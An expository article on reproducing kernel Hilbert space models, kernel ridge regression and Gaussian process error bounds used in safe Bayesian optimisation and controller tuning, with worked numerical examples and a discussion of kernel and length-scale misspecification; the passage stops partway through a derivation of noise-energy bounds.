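# Reproducing kernel Hilbert space models in safe and robust learning

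## What a kernel model is and why its values can be bounded

A reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) is a space of functions in which each function's norm, a single number, limits its value at every input. A kernel model is a function from such a space, fitted to data. Statisticians and numerical analysts have long used these models for regression, interpolation and numerical integration. Engineers also use them when a wrong prediction could break something, because the norm lets them calculate how wrong a prediction can be. The idea of a reproducing kernel dates from 1907, and Nachman Aronszajn and Stefan Bergman turned it into a general theory in the early 1950s.

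*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn et al., 2024) describes a typical case in which an engineer is tuning a controller. Each setting x has some performance f(x), which the engineer can only learn, with noise, by trying the setting. Settings whose performance falls below a threshold are unsafe, so the engineer must not try them even once. To judge after ten trials whether an eleventh setting is safe, the engineer needs an estimate of f(x) and a limit on the error of that estimate before trying it.

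The ten measurements alone can't supply this limit. If a function passes through all of them, adding a narrow enough spike at the eleventh setting produces another function that fits the data equally well, and the spike can give it any value there. We have to rule out such spikes in advance, and Fiedler and colleagues take it as clear that no progress is possible without some restriction on f. The hard part is finding a restriction that is believable and also yields a numerical limit.

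Limiting a function's average size does not bound its value at each input. *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning and Statistics* (Nüsken and Riabiz, 2023) gives the example of the functions xⁿ on the interval from 0 to 1. The integral of the square of xⁿ is 1/(2n + 1), which goes to zero as n grows, yet every function equals 1 at x = 1. So even a tiny average error does not rule out a large error at the one input that matters.

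The average lacks continuity of evaluation, the property that functions close in norm also have close values at each input. A Hilbert space is a vector space with an inner product, which supplies lengths and angles, and no missing limits. Nüsken and Riabiz show that the Hilbert spaces of functions with continuous evaluation are exactly the RKHSs. Anyone who requires both properties therefore gets a kernel, even if they never set out to use one.

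### Kernels and the spaces that belong to them

A kernel is a symmetric function k(x, x') of two inputs, usually thought of as their similarity. It has to satisfy one condition: for any inputs x₁, …, xₙ and any real numbers c₁, …, cₙ, the sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs is at least zero. In matrix language, the table of kernel values on any finite set of points is positive semidefinite. The standard example is the Gaussian kernel,

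k(x, x') = exp(−|x − x'|²/γ²),

where |x − x'| is ordinary distance and γ is the bandwidth, the scale on which two inputs count as near each other. The kernel equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they separate. Inputs need not be vectors, and there are kernels for strings, graphs and molecules too.

Now fix the second input of the kernel and let the first vary. The result, which we write k(·, x), is a function in its own right; for the Gaussian kernel it is a bump of height 1 centred at x. The RKHS of k is the Hilbert space of functions that contains all these bumps and in which

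f(x) = ⟨f, k(·, x)⟩

for every function f in the space and every input x. This is the reproducing property: to evaluate f at x, take its inner product with the bump at x. Every kernel has exactly one RKHS, so whoever picks a kernel has also picked a space of functions.

We can build the space by hand. Start with all finite weighted sums of bumps, f = Σ cᵢk(·, xᵢ). The reproducing property forces the inner product of two bumps to be k(x, x'), and so the squared norm of such a sum has to be

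‖f‖² = Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The positivity condition on the kernel guarantees that this is never negative. Adding the limits of convergent sequences of such sums completes the space.

The norm grows with a function's size and roughness. This is only a heuristic for most kernels, but the formula shows it directly for the kernel min(x, x') on the interval from 0 to 1. The RKHS of this kernel consists of functions with f(0) = 0, and the squared norm is the integral of the squared slope, so a function with a small norm can't rise steeply over a long stretch.

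The Gaussian RKHS is much more restrictive. All its functions are infinitely differentiable, and Nüsken and Riabiz point out that it contains no constant function except zero. An engineer who adopts a Gaussian kernel therefore rules out a performance curve that is constant at 1, probably without intending to.

### Two inequalities

Almost everything that follows in safe and robust learning with kernels starts from the reproducing property and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which an inner product is never larger than the product of the two norms. Apply both to f(x) = ⟨f, k(·, x)⟩. The squared norm of the bump k(·, x) is k(x, x), so

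|f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √k(x, x).

We call this the value bound. For the Gaussian kernel, k(x, x) = 1, so |f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ at every input. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025) show in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* that nobody can improve the bound without knowing more about f, because the largest value at x among functions of norm at most one is exactly √k(x, x). The bump at x, scaled to norm one, attains this value.

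For two inputs, subtract before applying Cauchy–Schwarz. Since f(x) − f(x') = ⟨f, k(·, x) − k(·, x')⟩,

|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ ‖f‖ · d(x, x'), where d(x, x')² = k(x, x) − 2k(x, x') + k(x', x').

Here d is the kernel distance, the distance between the two bumps as elements of the RKHS. We call this inequality the difference bound. For the kernel min(x, x'), the kernel distance is √|x − x'|. For the Gaussian kernel, it is √(2 − 2exp(−|x − x'|²/γ²)). This is at most √2 · |x − x'|/γ for nearby inputs and approaches √2 for distant ones.

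A function needs a large norm to have a narrow spike. Suppose f equals +1 at one input and −1 at another, and the kernel is Gaussian. If the inputs are one bandwidth apart, their kernel distance is about 1.12, so f must have a norm of at least 1.78. If they are a tenth of a bandwidth apart, the kernel distance is about 0.14 and the norm must be at least 14.2. A limit on the norm therefore still allows some spikes, but the norm a spike requires rises steeply as the spike gets narrower.

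In the controller example, suppose the engineer has a norm bound B = 3, so ‖f‖ ≤ 3. Suppose also that one noise-free trial gave a performance of exactly 2 and that the safety threshold is 1.5. Within a tenth of a bandwidth of the tried setting, f can drop by at most 3 × 0.141, or about 0.42, so every setting in that neighbourhood has a performance of at least 1.57 and is safe to try. The same inequality limits how far an adversary can move a kernel model's output by slightly changing its input, and certificates against perturbed inputs start from this limit.

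Both bounds are cases of a more general one. Estimate f(x) by any weighted sum Σ wᵢf(xᵢ) of values at measured points, and the same two steps give

|f(x) − Σ wᵢf(xᵢ)| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖k(·, x) − Σ wᵢk(·, xᵢ)‖.

With no measured points this is the value bound, and with one point and weight 1 it is the difference bound. The last factor contains only the kernel, the inputs and the weights, so anyone can compute it before seeing a single measurement. (Its value under the best choice of weights is the power function, which comes up again when we turn to error bounds.)

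The inequalities are theorems, but the bound B on ‖f‖ is an assumption about an unknown function. Even an explicit formula for f would not help much. Nüsken and Riabiz warn that the RKHS norm of a function written out in the usual way is very hard to compute in most cases, because one would first have to express the function as a combination of bumps. A fitted model is already in that form, with known coefficients, so its norm is easy to compute.

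### Fitting a model: kernel ridge regression

Suppose we have inputs x₁, …, xₙ with measurements y₁, …, yₙ. Kernel ridge regression picks the function in the RKHS that minimises

(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖².

The sum rewards agreement with the data, the norm term penalises roughness, and the positive number λ sets the exchange rate between them. This looks like a search through an infinite-dimensional space. By the representer theorem it is a search for n numbers, since the minimiser always has the form

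f̂ = Σ αᵢk(·, xᵢ),

a weighted sum of bumps at the data points.

To prove this, we split any candidate f into g + h, where g is a combination of the bumps at the data points and h is orthogonal to all of them. By the reproducing property, h(xᵢ) = ⟨h, k(·, xᵢ)⟩ = 0, so h vanishes at every data point. By Pythagoras, ‖f‖² = ‖g‖² + ‖h‖², so any nonzero h increases the penalty. Removing it lowers the total without changing the fit, so the minimiser has h = 0. The same argument works for any measure of misfit, not just squared error, that depends on f only through its values at the data points, and for any penalty that increases strictly with the norm. The misfit can be infinite for some values, which imposes hard constraints.

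Write K for the matrix with entries k(xᵢ, xⱼ), kₙ(x) for the column of values k(x₁, x), …, k(xₙ, x), y for the column of measurements and I for the identity matrix. Substituting the weighted sum into the objective leaves a convex quadratic problem in the coefficients, with the solution

f̂(x) = kₙ(x)ᵀ(K + nλI)⁻¹y.

If K is invertible, then as λ approaches zero, f̂ approaches the smallest-norm function that passes through every data point. Increasing λ shrinks f̂ towards zero.

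### The same formula from a Gaussian process

Gaussian process regression, which geostatisticians call kriging, reaches the same formula from a different direction. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. Let F be such a process with mean zero, and let the kernel be its covariance, so that k(x, x') is the covariance of F(x) and F(x'). The user supposes that nature drew the unknown function from this process and that each measurement is yᵢ = F(xᵢ) plus independent normal noise of variance σ². Conditioning on the data gives another Gaussian process, with mean and variance

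m(x) = kₙ(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y,

s²(x) = k(x, x) − kₙ(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹kₙ(x).

An example with one data point shows how the mean and standard deviation behave. With the Gaussian kernel, noise variance 0.1 and the measurement y₁ = 1, the mean at the measured input is 0.91 and the standard deviation is 0.30. One bandwidth away, the mean falls to 0.33 and the standard deviation rises to 0.94. Far away, they are 0 and 1, the same as before any data. If the measurement had been 50, the means would be fifty times larger but the standard deviations would be the same, because y doesn't appear in the formula for s².

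The mean m is identical to the kernel ridge regression estimate f̂ when σ² = nλ. This is an exact identity for any kernel and any data, given a prior mean of zero, and not an approximation for large samples. Kanagawa and colleagues trace it to a common geometry: each method approximates the quantity at x by its projection onto what the data points span, with covariance as the inner product in one case and the RKHS inner product in the other. (Readers who go to the original papers should watch the notation. Fiedler and colleagues, among others, write λ for the noise variance itself, which is nλ here.)

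Kernel ridge regression and Gaussian process regression can give the same prediction, but they rest on different assumptions. The usual analysis of kernel ridge regression assumes that the unknown function is fixed and lies in the RKHS, and that only the noise is random. Gaussian process regression treats the function as random too. Its interval m(x) ± 1.96s(x) therefore contains the true value with 95% probability on average over functions drawn from the prior, but not necessarily for the one function the engineer faces. If that function varies more than typical draws, the interval is too narrow. Surprising data won't widen it unless someone refits the kernel, because s doesn't depend on the measured values.

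Fiedler and colleagues add that s(x) describes uncertainty at one input at a time, while a safety argument needs limits that hold at all inputs and at every step of the experiment. Their problem is frequentist, with a fixed function and noisy information about it. The usual solution is to multiply s(x) by a larger factor β, which is calculated using the norm bound B.

### Eigenvalues, and why random draws fall outside the space

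There is a second way to write the norm, and it makes the gap between the two sets of assumptions precise. Take a continuous kernel on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and choose a way of weighting the inputs, say uniformly. Averaging a function against the kernel, f ↦ ∫ k(·, x')f(x')dx', smooths it. Certain functions φ₁, φ₂, … come out of this operation unchanged except for a factor. They are the eigenfunctions, and the factors μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … > 0 are the kernel's eigenvalues. By Mercer's theorem,

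k(x, x') = Σ μᵢφᵢ(x)φᵢ(x').

Every function in the RKHS is a combination f = Σ aᵢφᵢ, and its squared norm is

‖f‖² = Σ aᵢ²/μᵢ.

So the norm is a weighted sum that penalizes components with smaller eigenvalues more heavily. Weighting the inputs differently would change the eigenfunctions and eigenvalues, but not the kernel or the norm.

For example, Kanagawa and colleagues describe a family of kernels for periodic functions on the unit interval, indexed by a smoothness order s. The eigenfunctions are the constant function and the sines and cosines, and a wave that oscillates m times across the interval has eigenvalue m⁻²ˢ. With s = 2, a wave with average square 1 has norm 1 at frequency 1 and norm 100 at frequency 10. The faster the eigenvalues decay, the larger the norm of functions with fine detail, and the fewer functions have norm at most B.

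A draw from the Gaussian process with the same kernel has an expansion of the same kind, F = Σ Zᵢ√μᵢφᵢ, where the Zᵢ are independent standard normal variables. Substituting these coefficients into the formula for the norm cancels the eigenvalues and leaves Σ Zᵢ². Each term has an expected value of 1, so the sum grows without limit as terms are added. Kanagawa and colleagues call this argument a heuristic because the expansion converges in too weak a sense for the substitution to count as a proof. It is nonetheless a theorem that if the RKHS is infinite-dimensional, as it is for the Gaussian kernel, a draw from the process lies outside it with probability one. The mean m(x) always lies inside the RKHS because it is a finite sum of bumps.

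A function drawn from the prior therefore has no finite norm, so no value of B is large enough for it. A guarantee proved under one assumption doesn't automatically hold under the other, even though the two methods give the same prediction.

How much this matters in practice depends on the kernel. For the periodic kernels of order s (with s at least 2), the draws are less smooth than the space requires, but they lie in every space of the same family with order below s − ½. For the Gaussian kernel, the draws are infinitely differentiable and only just outside the space. Raising all the eigenvalues to a power just below 1 gives a slightly larger space that contains them.

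Kanagawa and colleagues review results showing that kernel ridge regression with λ = σ²/n converges at the best possible rate even when the unknown function has the finite smoothness of a typical Gaussian process draw, and so is too rough for the RKHS. These results are reassuring for large samples, but they don't give the engineer an error bound after ten trials. For that, the engineer has to choose explicitly between the two assumptions.

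### The contrast with deep networks

Once the kernel is fixed, a kernel model's prediction is a weighted sum of known functions, so the model is linear in its unknown weights. The fitting problem is convex and has a single best function as its solution. The norm of that function is √(αᵀKα), where α is the column of fitted coefficients. A deep network is nonlinear in its parameters because the weights in early layers change the features that later layers combine. Its training problem is generally not convex, so two runs on the same data can produce different functions. It also has no comparable norm that can be computed from its weights as easily as √(αᵀKα). In a certain limit of very wide networks, training reduces to regression with a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel, and the inequalities above apply again. Outside that limit, bounding a network's output requires a different method.

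## Choosing the kernel and fitting the model

A kernel-based error bound holds only for functions in that kernel's RKHS with norm at most B. An engineer who chooses a kernel for tuning a controller is therefore making a safety assumption before running any trials.

### How much smoothness each kernel demands

The linear kernel k(x, x') = x·x' is the most restrictive one in common use. Its RKHS contains only the functions w·x, with norm |w|. Adding 1 to the kernel allows an intercept, but the functions still can't curve.

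The Matérn kernels have an order ν, which sets the smoothness, and a length scale ℓ, which sets the distance over which inputs count as similar. With r for the distance between two inputs, the two simplest are

exp(−r/ℓ) for ν = 1/2, and (1 + √3r/ℓ) exp(−√3r/ℓ) for ν = 3/2.

Kanagawa and colleagues identify the RKHS for d inputs with the Sobolev space of order ν + d/2, which contains, roughly, the functions whose derivatives up to that order have a finite average square. With one input, the order is 1 for ν = 1/2 and 2 for ν = 3/2. If the performance curve has a kink at the setting where a motor reaches its maximum torque, the space for ν = 1/2 contains the curve, but the space for ν = 3/2 doesn't, because the slope jumps at the kink and the second derivative is infinite there. Neither space contains a curve with a jump.

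The Gaussian kernel assumes much more smoothness than the Matérn kernels. In terms of a length scale ℓ, it is exp(−r²/2ℓ²), so the bandwidth γ used earlier equals √2·ℓ. Its RKHS lies inside the Matérn space of every order, and all its functions are analytic, so a function's values on any small interval determine it everywhere. *Bumps and polynomials in RKHSs of translation-invariant kernels* (2021) proves that the only function in such a space that vanishes on an open set is the zero function, and that the space contains no nonzero polynomials, including constants. If an actuator has a dead zone, in which small commands produce exactly zero response, no Gaussian RKHS contains its response curve.

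Yet the Gaussian kernel is universal: on a closed and bounded set, functions in its RKHS come as close as we like to any continuous function. These two facts are compatible because the norms of the approximations can grow without limit. Take the constant function 1 again. *Worst-case optimal approximation with increasingly flat Gaussian kernels* (2019) describes the functions in the space as series of polynomials multiplied by exp(−x²/2ℓ²), so we can approximate 1 by

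exp(−x²/2ℓ²) · (1 + x²/2ℓ² + x⁴/8ℓ⁴ + …),

stopping the series after finitely many terms. Five terms already come within 0.02% of 1 wherever |x| ≤ ℓ, and the norm of this approximation is only 1.57. Fifty terms give a norm of 2.8, and the norm never settles. A constant is a mild case, and the norm grows much faster when the target has a kink or a dead zone. Universality is therefore little comfort to an engineer who has assumed B = 3, since that assumption excludes all the approximations with larger norms.

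Karvonen and Oates (2026), in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, argue that nobody should use the Gaussian kernel by default. They placed noise-free readings on a grid in one corner of a square region and computed the posterior variance everywhere else. The variance rose quickly away from the readings with Matérn kernels, but with the Gaussian kernel it was almost zero on a neighbouring patch that contained no readings. Such a low variance would be justified if the unknown function were analytic with a known norm. If the engineer picked the kernel for convenience, the error limit is likely to be far too small where there are no data. Karvonen and Oates accept that the Gaussian kernel often works, but they recommend a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 or 5/2 when there is no real prior information.

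Rounding errors can also make the fit fail. For 21 evenly spaced inputs on the unit interval and ℓ = 2, the condition number of the Gaussian kernel matrix, which measures how much solving the system amplifies rounding errors, is at least 10²⁴. Double-precision arithmetic fails at condition numbers somewhere between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰. Software packages avoid this by adding a small number to the diagonal (10⁻⁸ in GPy, 10⁻⁶ in GPyTorch), which amounts to assuming noise that may not exist.

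### What a wrong length scale does

For a kernel that depends only on x − x', the squared norm of f is, up to a constant, the integral over all frequencies of |f̂|²/k̂, where the hats denote Fourier transforms. For the bump f(x) = exp(−x²/2), |f̂|² falls off like exp(−ω²), and the transform of a Gaussian kernel with length scale ℓ falls off like exp(−ℓ²ω²/2). The integral is finite only if ℓ is below √2, and the squared norm is then 1/(ℓ√(2 − ℓ²)). Under the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2, the same bump has a finite norm at every length scale.

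| Length scale ℓ | Norm of the bump, Gaussian kernel | Norm of the bump, Matérn ν = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.89 | 2.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| 1.4 | 1.89 | 1.12 |
| 1.42 | outside the space | 1.12 |
| 3 | outside the space | 1.27 |

So increasing the length scale from 1.4 to 1.42 takes a smooth function out of the Gaussian RKHS. The function is still excluded on a bounded interval, because an analytic function has only one analytic extension. With a Matérn kernel, a wrong length scale changes the function's norm but not whether it belongs to the RKHS, which is another reason to prefer Matérn kernels.

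It is safer to choose ℓ too short than too long. *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2019) uses Adam Bull's lemma that when the length scales shrink, every function stays in the space and its squared norm grows at most by the product of the ratios of old to new length scale. For the bump, shrinking ℓ from 1 to 0.2 can increase the squared norm by a factor of up to 5, and the actual factor for the Gaussian kernel is 3.6. The engineer has to raise B to match. With six controller settings, halving every length scale can multiply the squared norm by up to 2⁶, which can require a B that is 2³ = 8 times larger.

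In *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) tested the bound with length scales that were too short and too long. They generated 50 functions of norm 2 and drew 10,000 sets of 50 noisy readings from each. When the true length scale was 0.5 and the model used 0.2, the bound held every time. It is guaranteed to hold unchanged in this case only if B, the assumed limit on the norm, also applies at the shorter length scale, a condition missing from their accompanying proposition. When the true length scale was 0.2 and the model used 0.5, the bound failed more often than permitted for 6 of the 50 functions at a permitted failure rate of 1%, and for 13 at a rate of 0.01%.

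These failures appeared only when the test functions came from an orthonormal basis of the space. Random weighted sums of bumps, the usual way to generate test functions, produced no excess failures, so a simulation study that uses them can make a wrong kernel look safe.

### Why tuning on the same data weakens a guarantee

Most users don't fix ℓ in advance. They choose the value that maximises the marginal likelihood, the probability density that the Gaussian process assigns to the readings. Suppose that two noise-free trials both return the value c, and write k for the kernel value between the two settings. Up to a constant, the log likelihood is

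−½ log(1 − k²) − c²/(1 + k).

As ℓ grows, k approaches 1. The first term then grows without limit while the second stays bounded, so the best length scale is infinite. At that limit the posterior standard deviation is zero everywhere, even though the model has been fitted to only two equal readings. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed* (2022) studies this behaviour for constant data of any size. Noise keeps the likelihood finite, but with equal readings it is still highest at the longest length scale allowed.

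Berkenkamp and colleagues give a less extreme example, a function that is almost linear apart from one bump. If the trials miss the bump, long length scales appear more likely, and the resulting intervals exclude the true function. Averaging over many plausible length scales doesn't help, because draws from a Gaussian process with such a kernel vary at a similar rate everywhere. The method therefore treats the readings in one region as evidence about all the others, even though functions in the RKHS can vary faster in some regions than in others. Safe exploration probably makes the problem worse, because it keeps the trials near settings already known to be safe.

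The standard frequentist bounds assume a kernel fixed in advance and hold with a stated probability over the noise. A kernel tuned on the same data depends on that noise, so the stated probability no longer applies. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe left the tuned case as an open question in 2021.

Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, derive error bounds for unknown length scales in a Bayesian setting. They put a prior on the length scales, use the data to find a range that contains the true ones with high probability, and compute the model's standard deviation at the short end of that range. They then enlarge the scaling factor so that the bound covers every length scale in the range. The enlargement includes the term 2‖y‖/σ, where y is the vector of readings and σ is the noise standard deviation.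 Ten readings near 2 with σ = 0.1 make this term about 126, which is too large to be useful, but the user may substitute a smaller number after checking how much the predictions vary across the range. The guarantee holds on average over the prior, and Capone and colleagues see no evident frequentist counterpart.

### Bounds for a function outside the space

Another approach is to accept that the kernel is wrong and limit how wrong it is. Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, assume that some function with norm at most B stays within ε of the true one at every input. Each reading is then off by at most ε beyond its noise. After t trials with assumed noise variance σ², these errors shift the prediction by at most ε√t/σ times the posterior standard deviation s(x). The limit on the error at x becomes

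(β + ε√t/σ) s(x) + ε.

With ε = 0.05, σ = 0.1 and ten trials, the addition to β is 1.6. After a thousand trials it is 15.8, but s(x) is much smaller near the tried settings. At a setting tried t times, s(x) is about σ/√t, so the resulting shift is about ε. Far from the data, the shift can be much larger. The engineer can lower ε by allowing a larger B, so the two have to be chosen together.

Bogunovic and Krause also treat the case of unknown ε, but they aim for low regret, the total performance lost by not always using the best setting. They show that a loss proportional to εT over T trials is unavoidable in general, and their second algorithm comes close to it without knowing ε. It uses intervals that may be invalid, and it may discard the best setting as long as it keeps a nearly best one. That is acceptable when a bad trial only lowers performance, but it gives no protection when a single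 bad trial breaks the machine.

The same goes for methods that adapt the length scale. Berkenkamp and colleagues shrink ℓ and raise B over the trials so that the assumed class of functions eventually contains the true one, but the intervals can be wrong until it does. *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2024) brings the regret bound logarithmically closer to that of an optimiser given the best length scale.

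Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe give a frequentist error bound for a wrong kernel, given a limit on how much the assumed and true kernel values differ. In their hard case, the bound covered the true function every time, but its average width was about 95. This made it useless for a kernel error of that size, because the functions had norm 2, which already limits their values to between −2 and 2.

### A working procedure

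The engineer should first put the inputs on comparable scales. In *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) find that for common kernels on image data, the eigenvalue of a pattern is close to a constant times a product of the data's variances along the directions involved. Kernel regression learns patterns with large eigenvalues first. If one input runs from 0 to 5,000 revolutions per minute and another from 0 to 1, the second will barely affect the model's predictions. Dividing each input by its permitted range fixes this without using any readings.

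The next choice is the kernel's smoothness, which should be based on knowledge of the system. Saturating actuators and switching rules create kinks, and friction can create jumps. If the smoothness is uncertain, a lower Matérn order is safer because its space contains those of the higher orders, although it needs more data.

The length scale should come from physics, a simulator or earlier experiments. It should be near the short end of the plausible range, and B should be stated for that same length scale. If tuning is unavoidable, tuning on one batch of trials and computing the bound from a fresh batch keeps the length scale independent of the noise in the fresh batch. The first batch may still have missed a bump in the function.

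Choosing the regularisation parameter λ requires less care. It is usually set so that nλ = σ², but Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe note that their bound remains valid whatever noise variance is assumed in the regression, provided the bound itself uses a correct limit on the real noise. A poor choice of λ makes the interval wider than necessary.

Finally, the engineer can check whether the function seems to be in the space. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, use the fact that a function belongs to an RKHS exactly when the norms of its interpolants stay below some fixed number, whichever interpolation points are chosen. Unbounded growth in these norms therefore signals a wrong kernel, and they say this growth is easy to detect.

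How easily a growing interpolant norm reveals that a function is outside the kernel's RKHS depends on the function. With the kernel min(x, x') and evenly spaced points on the unit interval, the interpolant joins the points with straight lines, and its squared norm is the sum of (change in f)²/(spacing). For f(x) = x, the norm is always 1. For a jump from 0 to 1, it is √n, a clear increase from 3.2 at ten points to 31.6 at a thousand. The function √x is also outside the space, but its norm rises only from 1.25 to 1.65 over the same range. The test also needs noise-free values, for example from a simulator, because interpolating noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would raise the norm to about 14 at a hundred points even if f were zero.

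### Computational cost and approximations

Exact kernel ridge regression takes time proportional to n³ and memory proportional to n². For 10,000 points, the kernel matrix fills 0.8 gigabytes, and factorising it takes about 3 × 10¹¹ operations, or a third of a second on a machine that performs 10¹² operations per second. For a million points, the matrix fills 8 terabytes and the factorisation takes almost four days. These requirements matter to someone learning from sensor logs, though not to an engineer with a few hundred trials.

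The Nyström method picks m of the n data points as centres and fits a weighted sum of the kernel functions at those centres to all n readings. This leaves m unknowns, and a direct solution takes time proportional to nm². Random Fourier features approximate the kernel instead. The method draws m random frequencies, represents each input by sines and cosines at those frequencies, and fits a linear model to them. The errors in the kernel values shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√m.

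Solvers that keep all n unknowns are harder to scale. The best-known ones repeatedly improve an approximate solution, using on the order of n² operations per step, and *Have ASkotch* (2024) puts their practical limit at around 100,000 points. Its own method updates one block of coefficients at a time to handle more points. Nyström solvers were limited by memory, because the fastest ones store an m × m matrix to speed up convergence. With 3.2 million centres, that matrix would take about 41 terabytes in single precision. *BLOKS* (Vitale, Meanti and colleagues, 2026) splits the centres into blocks and handles one small matrix at a time, which let it reach 3.2 million centres with accuracy comparable to or better than that of the best existing solvers.

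Good average accuracy on a benchmark is not enough to establish an error bound. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe identify two cases in which the bound still holds. The first is exact regression on a subset of the data, provided the user does not retune the kernel. The second is an approximation with known limits on its errors in the mean and standard deviation, provided the user adds those errors to the bound.

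Using the approximate model's own standard deviation is dangerous because it makes the model look most certain where it has no data. Every function in a Nyström model with a Gaussian or Matérn kernel approaches zero far from the centres, so a standard deviation computed within that model does too.

The inequality for weighted sums in the previous section also applies to an exactly solved Nyström prediction, because the prediction at x is a weighted sum of the readings, with weights that don't depend on the readings' values. For noise-free readings, the inequality bounds the prediction's error, provided the user measures the distance between bumps with the original kernel. Noise adds a further term that depends on the same weights. Computing the distance doesn't require storing an n × n matrix, but it takes about n² kernel evaluations for each input x, so checking each setting is slow.

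## Computing an error bound from the data

In the controller example, one noise-free trial showed that settings within a tenth of a bandwidth of the tested one were safe. Several trials together bound the unknown function more tightly than each does alone. The bound depends on what the engineer can assume about measurement errors, and the simplest assumption is that there are none.

### Readings without errors

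Suppose that yᵢ = f(xᵢ) exactly at n different inputs, that the kernel matrix K is invertible and that ‖f‖ ≤ B. Let f₀ be the interpolant, the smallest-norm function that passes through every reading. The formulas for kernel ridge regression, with the penalty reduced to zero, give

f₀(x) = kₙ(x)ᵀK⁻¹y and ‖f₀‖² = yᵀK⁻¹y.

Now write f = f₀ + h. The remainder h is zero at every data point, so it is orthogonal to f₀, as in the proof of the representer theorem. By Pythagoras,

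‖h‖² = ‖f‖² − ‖f₀‖² ≤ B² − ‖f₀‖².

Now apply the inequality for weighted sums from the first section to h. Since every h(xᵢ) is zero, it becomes

|h(x)| ≤ ‖h‖ · ‖k(·, x) − Σ wᵢk(·, xᵢ)‖.

The best weights make the last factor as small as possible, and its smallest value is the power function,

P(x) = √(k(x, x) − kₙ(x)ᵀK⁻¹kₙ(x)).

This is also the posterior standard deviation of Gaussian process regression with zero noise. Putting the two steps together,

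|f(x) − f₀(x)| ≤ P(x) · √(B² − ‖f₀‖²).

In *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (2025), Lahr, Köhler and colleagues trace this inequality to Golomb and Weinberger (1959), and the form given here to Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones (2021). P(x) depends only on where the engineer measured, while the square root depends on the readings. The square root is the largest norm h can have, given that f₀ already fits those readings.

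The inequality is the tightest possible without further assumptions. The difference between the bump at x and its best approximation by the bumps at the data points is zero at every data point, so f₀ plus any multiple of this difference still fits the data. If we choose the multiple so that the sum has norm B, the sum differs from f₀ at x by exactly the amount the inequality allows.

Here is a case small enough to work by hand. Take the Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − x')²/2), the readings f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 0.5, and the norm bound B = 2. The kernel value between the two inputs is e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.607. Solving the two equations K α = y gives the coefficients α₁ ≈ 1.102 and α₂ ≈ −0.169, so

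‖f₀‖² = yᵀα ≈ 1.102 − 0.084 = 1.018,

and the square root in the bound is √(4 − 1.018) ≈ 1.727. We need it only once, because it is the same for every x.

At x = 0.5, both kernel values are e^(−1/8) ≈ 0.8825. The prediction is 0.8825 × (1.102 − 0.169) ≈ 0.824, the power function is 0.1745, and the error is at most 0.1745 × 1.727 ≈ 0.301. At x = 2, the prediction is 0.047, the power function is 0.739, and the error is at most 1.277.

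If the safety threshold is 0.5, the engineer can now try x = 0.5, where the performance is at least 0.523. Using B in place of the square root would have given an error limit of 0.349 and a guaranteed performance of only 0.475, so the engineer could not have tried that setting. At x = 2 the performance is between −1.23 and 1.32, which is not much narrower than the range from −2 to 2 that the value bound gives without data. If ‖f₀‖ had been above 2, no function with norm at most 2 could have produced the readings, so B would have been too small.

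### Errors of limited size

Suppose now that each reading can be wrong by up to ε. The highest possible value at x is the maximum of f(x) over all functions f that have norm at most B and pass within ε of every reading. By the argument behind the representer theorem, the search can be limited to weighted sums of n + 1 bumps, one at each data point and one at x. The objective is linear in the n + 1 coefficients, the norm limit is a convex quadratic constraint, and the limits at the readings are linear constraints. The problem is therefore convex, and a standard solver finds the global maximum. Minimising f(x) over the same functions gives the lower limit.

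Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones gave a looser formula for this case in 2021. Scharnhorst and colleagues later posed the optimisation problem, which gives the tightest possible limits under these assumptions. In the two-point example with ε = 0.1, the performance at x = 0.5 lies between 0.404 and 1.225. Because the lower limit is below the threshold of 0.5, the engineer can no longer confirm that this setting is safe.

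Every convex problem of this kind has a partner, its dual, and here we can read the dual off the inequality for weighted sums. Choose any weights ν₁, …, νₙ. The value f(x) exceeds Σ νᵢf(xᵢ) by at most B times the distance between k(·, x) and Σ νᵢk(·, xᵢ), and each f(xᵢ) is within ε of yᵢ. So

f(x) ≤ Σ νᵢyᵢ + ε Σ |νᵢ| + B · ‖k(·, x) − Σ νᵢk(·, xᵢ)‖.

This holds for any weights, and the best weights lower the right-hand side to exactly the maximum of the first problem. A solver that runs out of time on the dual therefore still returns a valid, though loose, upper limit, while one that runs out of time on the first problem returns a value too low to serve as an upper limit.

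Solving a problem with n unknowns for every candidate setting is slow. Lahr, Köhler and colleagues found a simpler bound by limiting the errors in a different way. They assume a limit E on the energy of the noise, which is the sum of the squared errors. Their method treats the errors as a second unknown function, added to f. The readings are then exact values of the sum, and the derivation for noise-free readings applies almost unchanged. For any σ > 0 it gives

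f(x) ≤ m(x) + β · s(x), with β² = B² + E/σ² − yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y,

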